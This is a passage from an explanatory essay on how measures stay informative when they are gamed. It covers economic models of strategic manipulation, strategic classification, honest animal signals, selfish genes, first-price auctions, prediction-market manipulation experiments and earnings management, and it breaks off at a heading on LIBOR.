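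In the worked example, the market would end up at the fixed point, with a loss of 0.318. Every bank would then be making the best use of its data, but the data would be worse than if all the banks had shown restraint. Frankel and Kartik make the same argument about colleges that use admissions tests, and suggest that a more competitive college sector would probably make less accurate decisions. Government intervention or collusion could help in principle.

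The market still removes 68% of the loss, so competition does limited damage here. Frankel and Kartik show that, in their model, a positive fixed point is always better than ignoring the measure. But the advantage can be very small when the worst agents are the best at gaming. They suggest, for example, that sellers who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In an extreme case, a high weight makes the worst sellers fake so many reviews that their ratings nearly match the best sellers' ratings. The ratings then reveal almost nothing, and the only rule that fits its own data may produce this result. At about half that weight, gaming shrinks the differences between ratings by only half, and a committed evaluator can recover nearly all the information by doubling them.

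A decision-maker may be able to get the benefits of commitment without relying on restraint. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball 2019) extends the model to measures with several components that agents can distort to different degrees. As Frankel and Kartik describe this work, an intermediary combines the components into one score, which the decision-maker then uses as it likes. A lender who sees only the combined score can't put extra weight on the components that are easiest to game. If borrowers can quickly change how much of their credit limit they use, but not how long they have had credit, the intermediary can give more weight to the length of their history.

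### How much depends on the assumptions

The 71% depends on the numbers chosen. If the measure is three times as easy to manipulate (m = 3), the best weight falls to one-third and removes only 44% of the loss, while the fixed point removes 40%. Trusting the measure fully then causes nine times the loss of ignoring it.

An evaluator also has to know how much gaming to expect, which is hard to find out before using the measure. Small mistakes don't matter much. With m = 1, any weight from 0.4 to 0.75 removes more than 60% of the loss. But an evaluator who chose a weight of 0.59 because they believed m was 1 would have a loss of 1.26 if m was really 3, which is worse than ignoring the measure. The opposite mistake, choosing a weight of one-third when m is 1, still removes 54% of the loss. Overestimating gaming is therefore safer than underestimating it, at least in this example.

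The model's response formula assumes that agents calculate how much they would gain from gaming. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a computer science paper on behaviourally realistic strategic classification, cites recent evidence that people's manipulation differs substantially from what such calculations predict. This makes the exact weights less reliable, but the argument for using less weight than the fixed point depends on the weaker assumption that stronger incentives make the measure less informative.

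Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, where the reward plotted against the measure is a straight line. In slides for a talk on the paper, they say that other rules can typically do better, but that linear ones are simpler and easier to commit to (Frankel and Kartik, 2020). So 0.289 is the best result for linear rules, and a more complicated rule might reduce the loss further.

The squared-error calculation also doesn't show what happens among the highest scorers. The loss depends only on the variances of η and γ and the correlation between them, so a heavy tail in gaming ability doesn't change it if the variance stays the same. But if gaming ability had a heavy tail and quality followed a bell curve, a funder that backed only the top one in a thousand would mostly back exceptional gamers, much as it backed lucky proposals when reviewers' errors had a heavy tail.

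Finally, the basic model treats gaming as worthless to the evaluator and doesn't count its cost to the agents. Counting that cost strengthens the case for a lower weight. Under the cost assumptions above, moving from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces it by about a quarter. But gaming ability might be useful, since a student who prepares well for a test may also prepare well for university courses. Frankel and Kartik analyse an evaluator who wants to predict a weighted average of η and γ. When m is 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the evaluator should give the measure *more* weight than at the fixed point if γ accounts for more than about 38% of that average, because stronger incentives reveal more about gaming ability.

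### When the response is real improvement

Computer scientists study similar problems under the name *strategic classification*. According to *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026), Hardt and colleagues formalised the subject in 2016 as a game in which the evaluator publishes a rule and agents then change their observable features at a cost. The rule usually gives a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan.

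If gaming is equally hard for everyone, the evaluator can cancel its effect by raising the threshold. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone who would score at least 60 without gaming, and a loan is valuable enough that any applicant would raise their score by up to 10 points to get one. The lender sets the threshold at 70. Applicants who start at 60 or above will raise their scores to 70 if they need to, and those who start lower won't find the effort worthwhile. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the lender accepts exactly the same people as it would have with the original threshold and no gaming. The scores become less informative, though, because everyone who started between 60 and 70 now has exactly 70.

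Raising the threshold by the full amount is too strict if some of the response is real improvement. An applicant who pays off debts to qualify for a loan may become more likely to repay it. Shrivastava and colleagues model this by assuming that applicants who raise their score become as reliable as people who already had that score. For a single score, they prove that the most accurate threshold is at least as high as the one without strategic behaviour, and no higher than the one that treats all responses as gaming.

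Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can get agents to improve instead of gaming. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, cheat on the test, or look up the homework answers. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of looking up answers adds 3 points to the homework mark.

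If only the test counts, students will cheat, since an hour of cheating brings 3 points and an hour of studying brings 2. If the test and homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the average, while an hour of cheating on either one adds only 1.5. When marks rise steadily with effort, as they do here, studying is the best choice as long as the test makes up between one-third and two-thirds of the grade. The teacher can therefore get students to study without detecting cheating or finding a test on which studying is the quickest way to gain marks.

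This stops working if gaming is too easy. Suppose an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark. A student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of looking up answers, with 20 minutes to spare. No choice of weights can then make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that more complicated grading wouldn't help either, as long as higher marks never lead to a lower grade. In general, if any such rule can get people to put in a particular mix of efforts, a weighted sum can too.

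They suggest that a review platform could use the same principle by ranking restaurants on both their ratings and their number of visitors. A restaurant can pay people to raise either one, but better food raises both. This differs from Frankel and Kartik's reason for reducing the weight on a gamed measure. A platform that wants restaurants to improve has to let their actions affect the ranking, or they would have no reason to try.

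Kleinberg and Raghavan make the demanding assumption that the evaluator already knows how each kind of effort affects each measure. Agents improve only if they change something that causes the outcome the evaluator cares about, and *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* proves that designing rules to reward improvement is as hard as discovering the causal relationships. A lender, for example, may know that people with old accounts repay more often without knowing whether keeping an account open makes anyone more likely to repay.

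## How do animal signals and genomes survive cheats?

Animals also judge one another by measures that the judged animal can inflate, though nobody designs the rules. A peahen chooses a mate by his tail, and a male fiddler crab judges a rival by the length of the rival's claw. Biologists call such a measure a *signal*, the animal that produces it the *sender*, and the animal that responds to it the *receiver*. A signal is honest if it matches the quality that makes it worth responding to. Like other gaming, "cheating" and "bluffing" need not be deliberate.

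"Goal" is also shorthand. John and colleagues point out that a peahen may act as if she were maximising her offspring's fitness (roughly, their success in leaving descendants) without having that aim in mind. If females with a certain preference leave more descendants than others, the preference spreads, and biologists can treat healthy offspring as its goal. But a sickly male also leaves more descendants if a female chooses him, so selection favours males that look healthier than they are.

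### Signals that are hard to fake

Some signals depend physically on the quality they reveal. Biologists call such a signal an *index*, and it is harder to fake than most, though not impossible. Dwarf mongooses mark upright objects with scent, and the height of a mark indicates body size because bigger animals can reach higher. But McCoy and Haig (2020) report in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* that dwarf mongooses typically do a handstand to leave their marks. Undersized males mark higher than their size would predict, so the exaggeration is uneven and the marks become less informative.

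In the long-tailed dance fly, a female's abdomen size is no longer physically tied to how developed her eggs are. Males prefer females with swollen abdomens, which in a related species indicate well-developed eggs. But females swallow air to inflate pouches on the abdomen before they display, which hides the state of their eggs.

Red plumage is a less extreme case. Birds colour their feathers with carotenoid pigments, which they have to eat and metabolise, so many biologists regard a deep red as an index of health. *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers* suggests that male tanagers have evolved feather structures that make the red look deeper without more pigment. According to McCoy and Haig, females could evolve to recover the lost information by requiring a deeper red or by also judging something else, such as how vigorously a male dances. A female that ignored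 red would be at a disadvantage, because her sons might lack a colour that other females still preferred.

### Does an honest signal have to be costly?

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that ornaments such as the peacock's tail are reliable because they are a burden. He later extended this *handicap principle* to all signals, writing that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". The idea was controversial until *Biological signals as handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) presented a mathematical model. In this model, as in Spence's, a stronger signal is a greater burden for a low-quality male than for a high-quality one, so females can infer quality from it. Grafen concluded that the model vindicated Zahavi's major claims.

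Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model does not support Zahavi's handicap principle. In their reading, the principle is that waste itself makes a signal honest, whereas selection in the model favours males that invest efficiently. The model instead supports Zahavi's separate 1977 idea that males adjust their signals to what their condition allows. Penn and Számadó also cite later theoretical work showing that the costs honest senders actually incur are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

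A simple example shows why. Suppose a long tail attracts enough mates to give a male 4 extra offspring over his life.

- If the tail costs a healthy male 1 offspring and a sickly male 5, only healthy males gain by growing it, so the tail is honest.
- If it costs a healthy male nothing and a sickly male 5, it is just as honest, although the males that grow it pay nothing.
- If it costs both kinds 3, both gain by growing it. The tail is now expensive and tells females nothing.
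- If it costs both kinds 3 but brings a sickly male only 2 offspring, perhaps because he dies before he can use the extra matings, only healthy males gain. Unequal benefits have made the signal honest.

The important quantity is therefore what a cheat would gain or lose, and other animals can affect this. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* reports an experiment in which researchers altered the brightness of a facial stripe on a cooperative fish. Fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and fish with paled stripes received 1.5 times as much. The false signal put the fish at a disadvantage mainly because of how other fish responded to it.

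Penn and Számadó seem right that waste isn't a general requirement for honest signals, and they report no evidence that signals are honest *because* they are costly. Grafen still identified one way a signal can stay honest, whether or not it should be called a "handicap". Extravagance alone is poor evidence that a signal is honest. In the model in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, both honest and dishonest signals evolved to exaggerated sizes, although the honest ones grew larger because they also served as weapons.

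### How many cheats can a signal tolerate?

A receiver can do well by responding to a signal that is honest only on average. Suppose that responding to an honest signal gains the receiver g, responding to a false one loses it l, and a fraction p of signals are false. Responding is better than ignoring the signal as long as

(1 − p)g > pl, or equivalently p < g/(g + l).

A hypothetical bird meets insects with black and yellow stripes. Some are wasps, whose sting reduces the bird's fitness by 4 units, and the rest are harmless flies worth 1 unit as a meal. By avoiding striped insects, the bird saves 4 units with each wasp and misses 1 with each fly, so avoidance benefits it until flies make up 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the striped insects. If a sting reduced fitness by only 1 unit, the limit would be 50%. Receivers can tolerate many cheats when ignoring an honest signal is dangerous and being fooled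 does little harm.

Batesian mimicry is the resemblance of a harmless species to a harmful one. It shows *frequency dependence*, meaning that a type's success depends on how common it is. The stripes protect the flies well while the flies are rare, because a bird that attacks striped insects usually gets stung. As flies become more common, birds that attack are stung less often. Once flies make up more than 80% of the striped insects, selection favours birds that attack, and the flies lose their protection. The wasps, though unchanged, also lose some of theirs.

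Birds might also start to look more closely. Inspection takes time and can expose a receiver to predators, so accepting some deception may be better than detecting it. Suppose a close look always distinguishes a fly from a wasp, but the time and risk are as bad for the bird as missing 0.6 of a meal. When half the striped insects are flies, a bird that avoids them all misses an average of 0.5 meals per insect, so inspection isn't worthwhile. At 70% flies, it misses 0.7 meals per insect, and inspection becomes worthwhile. Mimics can therefore lead birds to inspect insects more closely before mimics become common enough to make the stripes useless.

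A signal can persist without doing receivers much good. When 20% of the striped insects are flies, birds gain an average of 3 units more per insect by avoiding them than by attacking them. At 60% the advantage is 1 unit, and at 80% it is zero. If the flies increased to the limit and stayed there, birds might go on avoiding stripes indefinitely without gaining anything. How much the signal helps receivers depends on whether something else keeps cheats well below the limit.

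Receivers sometimes evolve to stop responding. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* models plants that can warn their neighbours of an attack. A plant can gain an advantage over its neighbours by sending a false alarm, which makes them waste resources on defence. But selection then favours plants that ignore alarms, so false alarms are only temporary in this model. Nobody has tested whether real plants send them.

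### Bluffing crabs, mantis shrimps and spiders

A male fiddler crab has one enlarged claw, which can be up to 40% of his body mass, according to Reaney (2008). He fights with it and waves it to attract females. If he loses it, he can grow another that looks just as impressive but is more fragile, and other crabs can't see the difference.

In the Australian fiddler crab *Uca mjoebergi*, about 7% of males in a study population had these weaker claws. Males usually challenge rivals with claws of similar size, so many bluffers avoid a serious test. But they tend to lose when a male with a strong original claw tries to take their burrow, according to *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals*, a summary of research by Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell. Reaney's work indicates that bluffers also hold worse territories and mate less often.

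Muramatsu and Koga (2016), in *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*, observed fights in a wild population of another species, *Uca lactea*. Males with regenerated claws beat males with original claws in 41.7% of fights, and rivals didn't single them out for challenges. But males with original claws often persisted against opponents that looked larger, and they won 42.9% of their fights with males whose regenerated claws were longer than their own. This persistence limits what a bluffer can gain from a long claw, even though crabs can't identify bluffers by sight.

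Mantis shrimps compete for cavities in shallow tropical water and can strike hard enough to crack a crab's shell, but a newly moulted one can't fight effectively until its new skeleton hardens. The biologist Eldridge Adams watched hundreds of confrontations in Panama and found that mantis shrimps relied on threats most during this period, according to an account by the University of Rochester. These bluffs often drove rivals away, though a rival that attacked could easily have killed the bluffer. Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons then showed in a game-theoretic model that such bluffing can be stable. This is probably partly because a rival that ignores a genuine threat risks serious injury, which is worse than losing a cavity to a bluffer.

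Spiders provide better experimental evidence. Male *Pisaura mirabilis* court females with prey wrapped in silk, but sometimes they wrap an empty exoskeleton or part of a plant instead. Albo, Winther and colleagues (2011), in *Worthless donations*, ran 20 trials in each of four groups, giving males protein-enriched flies, ordinary flies, worthless items or nothing. All 40 males with flies mated. So did 12 of the 13 males that wrapped and offered a worthless item, but only 9 of the 20 given nothing.

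The females discovered the deception after they began to feed, and then cut short the transfer of sperm. They kept all 40 genuine gifts but only 1 of the 12 worthless ones. Because females mate with several males, the shorter transfer probably reduced the cheating male's share of the offspring. Cheating males therefore got as many matings as honest males but gained less from each. The experiment found no clear harm to the females' egg numbers or lifespans, but each female received only one gift, and a single fly may be too small a meal to affect either.

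Cheating is also common outside the laboratory. Albo and colleagues opened 16 gifts carried by wild males and found that 38% contained only exoskeletons. McCoy and Haig cite a later study in which males offered worthless gifts in 58% of field trials. In another spider, *Paratrechalea ornata*, 70% of gifts in nature are worthless (Pandulli-Alonso, Quaglia and Albo, 2017, *Females of a gift-giving spider do not trade sex for food gifts*).

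Gift-giving has nevertheless persisted in *Paratrechalea ornata*. In *Beyond the prey*, Pavón-Peláez, Franco-Trecu and colleagues (2022) report that worthless gifts bring males about as many matings as real ones, and that the matings last about as long. Pandulli-Alonso and colleagues found that hungry females mated about as often as well-fed ones, which is hard to explain if females mate to get food. The silk might still reveal a male's condition, since Albo and colleagues note that *Pisaura mirabilis* males in poor condition have trouble making gifts. But the study that McCoy and Haig cite found no link between worthless gifts and poor condition, so this explanation remains uncertain.

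### The pregnancy hormone

McCoy and Haig argue that human embryos have been inflating a signal of their own quality for millions of years. The embryo is the agent in this case, and the evaluator is the mother's body. A pregnancy takes a great deal from the mother, so selection favours mothers whose bodies end it early if the embryo is unlikely to survive. At least 22% of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception.

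An early pregnancy depends on progesterone, a hormone that maintains the lining of the uterus. Progesterone comes from the *corpus luteum*, a temporary gland that forms in the ovary after it releases an egg. Luteinizing hormone from the mother's pituitary gland keeps the corpus luteum working. If the corpus luteum fails before about the seventh week, when the placenta can make enough progesterone by itself, the pregnancy ends.

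Embryos of monkeys, apes and horses produce chorionic gonadotropin, the hormone that pregnancy tests detect. It mimics the mother's luteinizing hormone and keeps the corpus luteum working even when her own hormone falls. McCoy and Haig suggest that this began as a kind of forgery, because an embryo could prolong a pregnancy that the mother's body would otherwise have ended. Later the hormone may have become a sign of the embryo's health, because it is a complex protein and a healthier embryo would probably make more of it. Selection would then have favoured mothers whose bodies required a high dose to continue the pregnancy.

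A higher requirement also rewarded any embryo that could raise its dose without being healthier. Embryos could do this by making the hormone faster. A single set of human chromosomes now has six copies of a gene for part of chorionic gonadotropin, whereas a rhesus macaque's has three. Embryos could also make each molecule last longer. Luteinizing hormone has a half-life of 21 to 25 minutes, but human chorionic gonadotropin's ranges from 11 to 462 hours. Doubling either the production rate or the half-life doubles the concentration in the mother's blood.

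Once every embryo had inherited these advantages, the requirement could rise to match, so that differences in dose again reflected differences in health. The signal would remain somewhat informative, but through inflation embryos would have come to need enormous amounts of hormone to pass a test that once required much less. The gene copies and the longer half-lives are well established, but the sequence of events is a reconstruction. The amount of luteinizing hormone needed to sustain a pregnancy rises rapidly only in mammals whose embryos produce the imitation, which is some evidence for this sequence.

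Keegan and Patten (2022) offer another explanation in *Selfish evolution of placental hormones*, in which the hormone need not indicate anything about health. The genes for the distinctive parts of the two hormones are neighbours on chromosome 19, so children usually inherit them together. Suppose one version of this pair lowers the mother's output of luteinizing hormone and raises the embryo's output of the imitation. A mother with one copy produces too little hormone to sustain an early pregnancy. Embryos that inherit this version make up the shortfall, while those that don't are likely to die.

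If embryos without this version are a fraction t less likely to survive than their siblings, and the mother has a fraction s fewer surviving children over her life, the version spreads when t > 2s. If all the embryos without it die (t = 1), it can spread even if it leaves the mother with 49% fewer surviving children. The actual loss could be much smaller, because a woman who loses an early pregnancy can often conceive again soon. Keegan and Patten say that both their explanation and McCoy and Haig's could be true. Only McCoy and Haig's could account for changes in the gene for the hormone's receptor, which is on a different chromosome.

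### The parliament of genes

A gene that spreads in this way without helping its carriers is a *selfish genetic element*. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, define these elements as stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if this does nothing for the organism or harms it. The genes are the agents here, and the measure is the number of copies that reach the next generation. An animal usually passes each of its two copies of a gene to half its offspring, so a gene can become more common only by helping the animal survive and reproduce. A selfish element games this measure by getting into more than half the offspring. Such elements are widespread across the tree of life (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026, *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*).

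The biologist Egbert Leigh proposed that organisms still function despite selfish genetic elements because their other genes form a "parliament". A selfish element that harms an animal also makes almost every other gene in that animal less likely to be passed on. Any of those genes could mutate into a suppressor, and because there are so many of them, one probably will.

Scott and West (2019) examine this argument with mathematical models and simulations in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. They consider genetic elements that gain by pushing a trait, such as the ratio of sons to daughters, away from what is best for the animal. A gene that suppresses this distortion spreads if it harms the animal less than the distortion does.

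In one version of their model, a suppressor reduces an animal's number of offspring by 10%. A weak distorter gets into 55% of a carrier's offspring instead of 50%, and reduces the number of those offspring by 5%. It spreads through the whole population, because a suppressor would reduce the number of offspring more than the distorter does. A stronger distorter gets into 80% of offspring and reduces their number by 30%. It also spreads at first, but this makes a suppressor worthwhile. Once suppressed, the distorter has no advantage and disappears.

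A distortion can therefore last only if it does no more harm than suppressing it would. Scott and West think suppression usually does little harm. In fruit flies, for example, a gene called *nmy* suppresses a sex-ratio distorter by destroying the RNA copied from it, which probably takes very little energy. In the model, if suppression reduced the number of offspring by only 1%, a distortion that reduced it by more than 1% could not persist for long.

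Selection among distorters favours those that transmit themselves best, even when a weaker one would escape suppression. In the version just described, a stronger mutant replaces the weak distorter, then a still stronger one replaces that, until the harm exceeds 10% and suppressors begin to spread. Stronger distorters also tend to disappear sooner once suppression has begun.

Suppressors still take time to arise. How long a trait stays distorted depends on what share of the genome would benefit from the distortion. In human females, about 4% of genes would gain from a bias towards daughters. If new distorters and new suppressors are equally likely to arise at any gene, suppressors arise 24 times as often, because 96% of genes can produce them and only 4% can produce distorters. Averaged over evolutionary time, the distortion is then about one twenty-fourth of its full strength. In Scott and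 West's model, this average does not depend on the size of the genome or its overall mutation rate, as long as distorters rarely overlap.

### When a distorter gets ahead

Scott and West's equations track gene frequencies in a large population, so they don't show a population dying out before a suppressor arises. This could happen if a gene on the X chromosome prevented males from producing sons. A male normally passes his X chromosome only to his daughters, who make up half his offspring. A male with this distorter would have only daughters and pass the gene to all of them, so it could spread even as males became dangerously scarce.

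The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed mathematically that an X chromosome with complete control over its own transmission would drive a population extinct. *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis* reproduces this result in a new model, in which the population briefly grows and then collapses. *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* cites real collapses in laboratory colonies of fruit flies, and a crash among wild *Drosophila neotestacea* in Washington State after an X-linked distorter had produced an all-female population.

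Frequency dependence often helps prevent such collapses. If a population has 80 females and 20 males, the average male has four times as many offspring as the average female, because every offspring has one mother and one father. Genes elsewhere in the genome that restore the production of sons therefore have a large advantage. Some wild populations of the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* have a distorter that favours males instead, and carriers pass it to 80–90% of their offspring when they mate with susceptible strains. According to *Heritable strategies for controlling insect vectors of disease*, populations with this distorter also have substantial resistance to it, so their sex ratios are not severely biased.

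A large advantage for resistance helps only if a resistant gene exists or arises in time. Some distorters may also be weak for mechanical reasons, which gives the population longer to respond. *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive* suggests that the fruit-fly gene *Stellate* is one of these, because the way chromosomes separate during sperm production prevents it from reaching all the offspring, even without its suppressor. Biologists can mostly study only surviving populations, so their samples probably overrepresent effective suppressors and weak distorters.

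## Why do markets work when bids, prices and accounts are gamed?

People can write the rules of a market with gaming in mind, whereas nobody designed animal signals or genomes to withstand cheats. In a *first-price auction*, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Bidders therefore have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, but the item still usually goes to whoever values it most, or to someone who values it nearly as much.

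### Bids that understate everyone's value

Suppose Alice and Bob are bidding for a painting. Each one's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows the other's. The economist William Vickrey analysed this example in 1961. If Bob always bids half his value, his bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b from Alice wins with probability 2b. If the painting is worth v to her, her expected gain is

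(v − b) × 2b,

which is largest when b = v/2. Bidding half is therefore Alice's best response to Bob's bidding half, and the same is true for Bob.

Both bidders bid only half of what the item is worth to them, but the one who values it more still wins. Anyone who understands the auction can also double the bids to recover the true values, just as a reader could correct inflated recommendation letters by subtracting five points.

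The seller loses nothing on average either. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the winning bid, which is half the winner's value, averages 1/3. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding the best strategy. The seller then receives the lower of the two values, which also averages 1/3. More bidders reduce the understatement. With ten bidders of this kind, each one's best bid is 90% of their value.

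This works neatly because the bidders are alike. When they differ, they may shade their bids by different amounts, and the wrong person can win. Suppose the painting is always worth 1 to Alice, while Bob's value can still be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, Alice bids unpredictably between 0.5 and 0.75. If Bob's value is 0.75, he bids 0.67 and wins 55% of the time, although the painting is worth more to Alice.

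Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient*, prove a limit on how bad such mistakes can be. On average, the item's value to the winner is at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86%, of what it would be if the bidder with the highest value always won. The result covers any number of bidders and any mixture of strong and weak ones. It assumes a single item, independent values, and an equilibrium in which no bidder could do better by changing strategy. The worst case has one bidder with a value of 1 and many rivals whose values never exceed about 0.73.

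Computer scientists call this worst-case ratio the *price of anarchy*. It is useful when a designer can't forbid strategic behaviour or predict its exact form. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) relies on the fact that, in any equilibrium, no bidder would gain by switching to another bid. It therefore doesn't need to calculate the equilibria of unequal bidders, which are often too complicated to describe.

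A simple version of the argument guarantees half the highest value. The bidder with the highest value could always bid half of it. If that bid would win, the bidder would keep the other half as profit. If it would lose, somebody else must be paying the seller at least that much. The bidder's actual strategy does at least as well as this alternative, so the bidders' profits and the seller's revenue, which add up to what the item is worth to the winner, average at least half the highest value. A more careful choice of alternative bids raises the guarantee to about 63%, and Jin and Lu reached 86% by working out the worst case directly.

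The guarantee doesn't protect the seller's revenue. If the painting were worth 100 to Alice and at most 1 to Bob, Alice could bid 1 and be sure of winning. The right person would get the painting, but the seller would receive only 1% of what it was worth to Alice.

### Pushing the price in a prediction market

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 60 cents suggests that the event has about a 60% chance. Traders can move the price by buying or selling shares, and some politicians have bet on themselves to make their election look more likely.

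A manipulator who distorts a price also, in effect, pays other traders to find the error. Suppose careful research would put an event's chance at 60%. If the market price is 62 cents, a trader who does the research and sells expects to gain 2 cents per share. If a manipulator pushes the price to 80 cents, the expected gain is 20 cents. A trader who spends $1,000 on research can then expect to recover it by selling 5,000 shares instead of 50,000.

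Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, model this idea mathematically. The other traders know that a manipulator may be present but not what price the manipulator wants, so they correct for the manipulation they expect on average. Greater uncertainty about the manipulator's target can make prices more accurate on average, because it makes informed trading more profitable and so encourages more traders to become informed.

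The laboratory evidence is mixed. In a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter, some traders had an incentive to push prices away from the truth. The other traders compensated by changing the prices they would accept, and the market remained as accurate as before. But the experiment followed a 1980s design whose main findings largely failed to replicate in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020). A modified design in that paper did combine traders' information reliably. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found that well-funded manipulators with a single aim could make prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them.

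In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested manipulation on a much larger scale outside the laboratory. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly divided 817 markets on the website Manifold into three groups. They raised the price by 5 percentage points in one group, lowered it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. If other traders had fully corrected the changes, the average gap between the raised and lowered markets would have fallen from 10 points to zero.

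| Time after the trade | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the change undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | about 10 points | 0% |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

This contradicts the common view that other traders quickly undo manipulation. An earlier racetrack experiment had supported that view, because the effects of large random bets vanished within about 20 minutes. But the experimenter cancelled those bets after about 12 minutes, while Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in place. Regular horse bettors may also agree more closely on what the odds should be.

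Busier markets recovered faster. After a week, markets with above-median trading in the previous day (or any trading, if most markets had none) had undone 51% of the change, compared with 19% in quieter ones. Markets on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, had undone 47%, compared with 23% for the rest. This second difference is statistically weaker, but it is what one would expect if a second estimate helps traders recognise a wrong price.

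Rasooly and Rozzi use a model to explain why a price distortion might last. Traders who disagree with a price bet against it, but each risks only a limited amount of money. In a simulation with 11 traders, they undid only about 40% of a 5-point change, even after prices had settled. Traders may also treat the new price as evidence and change their own estimates. If they all adopt the market's estimate as their own, nobody has a reason to trade and the distortion stays.

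Traders also had little to gain by correcting the price, so few people would do much research to do it. Manifold used its own currency, mana, which users could turn into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, to move by 5 points. In a market that started at a correct price of 50%, a trader who undid even a 200-mana push could expect to gain less than 10 mana, or 10 cents.

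The experimenters later repeated the test in 110 markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16. Other traders again undid some of the change, but a gap remained on every day of the six-day follow-up. These markets were still small, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a change of the same size might last longer in a very large one, because undoing it would take more money and other traders might think that whoever made such an expensive trade was better informed. They also note that a determined manipulator could keep trading, whereas they traded only once in each market.

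A price can still be useful when a distortion lasts. After 60 days, the average market was within about 3 points of where it would otherwise have been, which hardly matters when comparing a 20% chance with an 80% one. It matters more if a decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 50%. People may also stop using good information because they fear manipulation. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers relied too little on market prices when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when there was none.

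### Company accounts

Investors judge companies partly by their reported earnings, which managers can influence without breaking accounting rules. A manager might raise earnings by estimating that fewer customers will fail to pay, or by cutting advertising just before year-end. Managers have a particular reason to do this when the company would otherwise report a small loss.

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, looked for signs of earnings management across many companies. If nobody managed earnings, tiny losses should be about as common as tiny profits. They found unusually few tiny losses and unusually many tiny profits. Changes from the previous year's earnings showed the same pattern, with too few small decreases and too many small increases. They estimated that 30–44% of companies heading for a small loss managed their earnings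 to report a profit.

With a newer statistical test, Degiannakis and colleagues rejected some researchers' suspicion that the gap came from how the studies chose companies or adjusted for their size. They also found no gap in estimates of what earnings would have been without earnings management. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) point to evidence that the gap varies with the benefits and drawbacks of reaching the benchmark, which also suggests that managers are responding to incentives.

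The gap does not reliably show how much companies manage their earnings. It seems to have disappeared among American companies in later years, but *Earnings management in the aftermath of the zero-earnings discontinuity disappearance* reports that from 2002 to 2011 companies with small profits and those with small losses were both inflating their earnings. If companies on both sides of zero do this, the distribution of earnings can look smooth.

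John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a paper published in 2005. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this meant a small loss of value. In 2013 the same three researchers and Ilia Dichev reported a survey of 169 finance chiefs at public companies, who estimated that about 20% of companies misrepresent their performance in any given period by managing earnings, typically by about 10% of earnings per share. The finance chiefs were mostly judging other companies, so their estimates are informed guesses.

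If they are roughly right, that would explain why earnings remain informative. A company that earned $1.00 per share and reports $1.10 will look better than one that honestly reports $1.05, but not better than one that earned $2.00. Investors who expect some exaggeration can also allow for it, though they can't tell exactly which companies are exaggerating.

The effects of many accounting choices also reverse later. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year but reports $110 million by recording $10 million of next year's profit early. The next year starts $10 million short, so the company has to record $20 million early to report $110 million again. By the fifth year, it has to record $50 million early. Auditors and investors can also compare profits with the cash coming in, and a company that keeps reporting profits without earning cash may eventually go bankrupt.

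These checks work less well when managers change the business instead of the accounts. Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* presents evidence that companies do this to avoid reporting losses. One method is to produce more than the company can sell. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million and sells 100,000 units. If it makes only those units, each carries $10 of the fixed costs. If it makes 125,000, each carries $8, so the cost of the units sold falls by $200,000 and reported profit rises by the same amount. The other $200,000 of fixed costs stays on the books as part of the value of the 25,000 unsold units. The report follows the rules and may still help investors rank companies, but the owners have paid to make goods the company hasn't sold.

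### How LIBOR failed

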